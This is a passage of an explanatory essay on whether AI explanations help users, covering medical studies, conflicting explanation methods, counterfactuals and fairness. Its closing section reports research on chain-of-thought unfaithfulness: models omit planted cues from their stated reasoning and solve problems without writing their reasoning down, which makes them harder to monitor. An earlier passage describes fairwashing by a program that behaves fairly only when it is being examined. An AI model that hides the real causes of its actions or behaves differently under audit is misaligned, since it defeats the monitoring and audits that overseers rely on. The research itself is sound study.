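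The best evidence that explanations help users comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

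Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it didn't. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, though this also removed cases where the AI's help mattered most.

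Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly show this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists in both groups accepted the diagnosis about 30 percent of the time. Radiologists given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses accepted a wrong first choice 80 percent of the time, so the form of an explanation can matter a great deal.

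Heat maps look less promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

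*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports an exception, a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But a meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues found that, on average, explanations added no benefit beyond that of the predictions alone. This favours London's side of the argument when a hospital is choosing between a well-tested opaque program and a less accurate one with explanations, because the hospital can't count on the explanations to help its doctors catch the less accurate program's extra mistakes.

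### Different reasons for one refusal

An explanation can also mislead because another method would have given a different one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) named this problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations, used the answers to define measures of disagreement, and examined how often methods disagree in practice. Of the interviewees, 84 percent had met the problem in their daily work.

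Some disagreement arises because methods make different approximations to a complex model, and some of them may simply be wrong. But it can occur even when every explanation is accurate. The lender's three-part formula gave the refused applicant 3 points when she needed 4. Here are three correct accounts of that score:

| Account | Income | Missed payment | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points she earned or lost | +4 | −3 | +2 |
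| Compared with the average applicant | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Compared with a successful borrower on the same income | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Only the missed payment counted against her in the top row, while all three facts did in the middle row. A lender might worry that its points for years at an address put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. It could send everyone the version in the top row, and few people would think to complain about something that had apparently earned them 2 points.

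Whoever supplies the explanation therefore has power over the complaint. Requiring fidelity doesn't remove that power. The Court of Justice told companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", and all three rows truthfully describe the same procedure. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that a company could in theory shape an explanation to make people less likely to contest a decision. This weakens the argument from contestation wherever the lender is allowed to choose the method after seeing the case.

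*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for engineers to adjust how much explanation methods disagree, alongside accuracy, when they train a model. Reducing disagreement would spare a data scientist from choosing between conflicting lists. It would help the applicant less, because two methods can agree and both omit what she needs to know. It could even remove a useful warning that the model is hard to summarise.

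A regulator could instead require lenders to fix the method and the comparison in advance and use them for everybody. A lender could still choose a flattering method, but it would have to use that method even in cases where another would suit it better. Because this formula is so short, the lender could also just publish it.

### Contesting a decision or improving the next one

Most of these experiments involved people who use a system, not people about whom it is used to make decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between a refused applicant contesting the decision, which aims to change a past result, and seeking *recourse*, which aims to change a future one. Counterfactuals are the standard tool for recourse, but Huang and Grote argue that they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation, which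 are often what an applicant needs to contest.

The engineer whose fifteen years' experience the software recorded as five shows why. She would see the mistake at once if the employer told her, "With ten years' experience, you would have got an interview." But the employer could just as truthfully tell her, "With a master's degree, you would have got an interview", and she might enrol on a course she didn't need. The counterfactual exposes the error only if it happens to mention the wrong entry.

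Experiments give some support to the use of counterfactuals for recourse. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), people played a game called Alien Zoo, in which they had to work out how to make a population of aliens grow. Some players learned after their choices what would have produced a better result, and from the fourth round on they clearly outperformed players who received no explanation. Players who learned only what would have produced a worse result did no better than those without explanations.

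*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. Players did better when the suggested alternative was as close as possible to what they had done than when it was chosen for being plausible, but they were no better at stating which plants mattered. This is good enough for recourse, since an applicant can follow useful advice without understanding the model, but it is a problem for contestation, where she has to say what went wrong.

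Results outside the game are mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier experiments, including one where counterfactuals helped people predict an app's decisions better than causal explanations did, and another where they helped no more than giving no explanation. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable result, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than such a list. This supports Rudin's objection that a lender can't know which change an applicant would find easiest.

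People may also find advice easy to act on but be unable to follow it. A refused borrower, for example, may agree that "earn another 500 euros a month" is clear advice and have no way of doing it. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire on how easy people find it to act on an explanation, and leaves the link to whether they can actually do so for future research.

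None of these experiments followed refused applicants to find out whether an explanation got a decision reversed, the outcome on which the strongest legal and moral arguments for explanation depend. The findings so far are better evidence that explanations help people plan under an institution's rules, which Vredenburgh calls agency, than that they help people correct the institution's mistakes. They don't show that explanations are useless for contesting decisions. The experiments didn't test the effect of providing a record of the data used, which would have helped the engineer most.

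Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. If the engineer entered her true details and the software recommended an interview, she would know that something in her file was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise finds counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that produces if-then rules) of limited value for contesting decisions. Both works are theoretical, so Huang and Grote's proposal needs testing too. Applicants who already suspect an error would probably benefit most from it.

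### Unequal explanations

A lender could refuse women and men at the same rate and still give one group worse explanations. Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications on fairness and explanation, treat this as a separate kind of unfairness. Their definition compares people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision but belong to different groups, *a* and *b*:

P(explanation | relevant facts = x, group = a) = P(explanation | relevant facts = x, group = b)

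A person's group membership should not affect their chance of getting any particular explanation. In the paper's example, two applicants with the same finances both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference in treatment.

Post-hoc methods can themselves create inequality. If the training data contain few people like the applicant, the model may behave more irregularly in cases like hers, so LIME's simple formula may be less faithful. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study by Begley and colleagues as evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. If so, members of minorities will more often lose challenges because they disputed a reason that wasn't the real one.

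Popoola and Sheppard also set out five requirements for a fair system of explanation. It should apply the same criteria to similar people, give a person the same explanation she would get if only her group were different, show no systematic difference between groups overall, and give advice that takes equal effort for each group to follow. Fifth, all groups should be equally able to understand, contest and act on what they are told. They report that existing measures can at least approximate the first four requirements, but none covers the fifth.

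That gap matters most when people contest decisions. Two applicants could receive the same letter, but only one might have a lawyer in the family, as Kyle Behm did. Changing the explanation method would not give the other applicant a lawyer, so the case for Vredenburgh's free expert help is stronger here than the case for a better chart.

Auditors can't rely on explanations to prove that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard describe *fairwashing*, in which a company presents an auditor with a model or stand-in that looks fairer than the system it uses. Because methods such as LIME test a model on invented cases, a dishonest lender could design a program that gives fair answers to cases that look invented and unfair ones to real applicants. The explanations would then describe the fair behaviour. Popoola and Sheppard conclude from such examples that no method with access only to a model's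 inputs and outputs can certify that its explanations are fair.

The proof depends on the program behaving differently when it is examined. An auditor can make that harder by submitting real applications or demanding access to the model. But the result still weakens the argument from accountability when the only evidence is post-hoc explanations supplied by the company under investigation. Popoola and Sheppard rate models that are transparent by design as best able to meet their requirements. Even these models don't guarantee equal burdens. Under the lender's published formula, a recent immigrant would still have to wait for years at one address.

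### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain-of-thought*. These written steps are part of the output, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation inside the network that produces each word. They can still look like the ideal explanation because they are in plain language and come from the system itself.

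*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake in a crucial step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

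In another test, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and justifies it without mentioning the professor, its explanation has left out a cause of its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applied this test to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the three reasoning models in that study were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but adds that the study used only one type of cue. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

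Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions. A lender could try this by asking whether Anna is a riskier borrower than Ben, and then whether Ben is riskier than Anna. A model that answers yes both times, with a sensible argument for each, can't have based both answers on those arguments. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

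The problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A model that can solve more of a problem without writing down its reasoning can more easily leave out the decisive step.

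This is a serious weakness for safety, because a developer who reads only the agent's explanation may miss what drove a harmful action. It is less of a problem for contesting a loan decision if the lender has to stand by the reasons it gives, since an applicant can still disprove a false one. But if the lender's agent correctly cites her debts and omits that her nationality also counted against her, the explanation won't reveal the discrimination. An auditor could still find it by changing the nationality on her application and running the agent many times, which doesn't depend on the agent's explanation being true.

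Researchers are also learning to interpret the network directly. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the model's running calculation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that researchers can describe a calculation as compactly with neurons as with the learned features they had used instead. This challenged many researchers' conclusion that single neurons mix unrelated concepts too much to be worth studying. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and proposed that most neurons are understandable.

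In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the standard objections to using neurons as the basis for interpretability at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The inputs that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its contribution is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

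An explanation made of readable parts isn't necessarily short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The conflict NIST describes between complete and understandable explanations appears here on a much larger scale.

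So far, these methods are more useful to investigators than to applicants. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results support the arguments from safety and accountability, provided that auditors have access to the model's internals. A lender telling an applicant why its agent refused her would still have to reduce many neurons' contributions to a few sentences, and again choose what to leave out.
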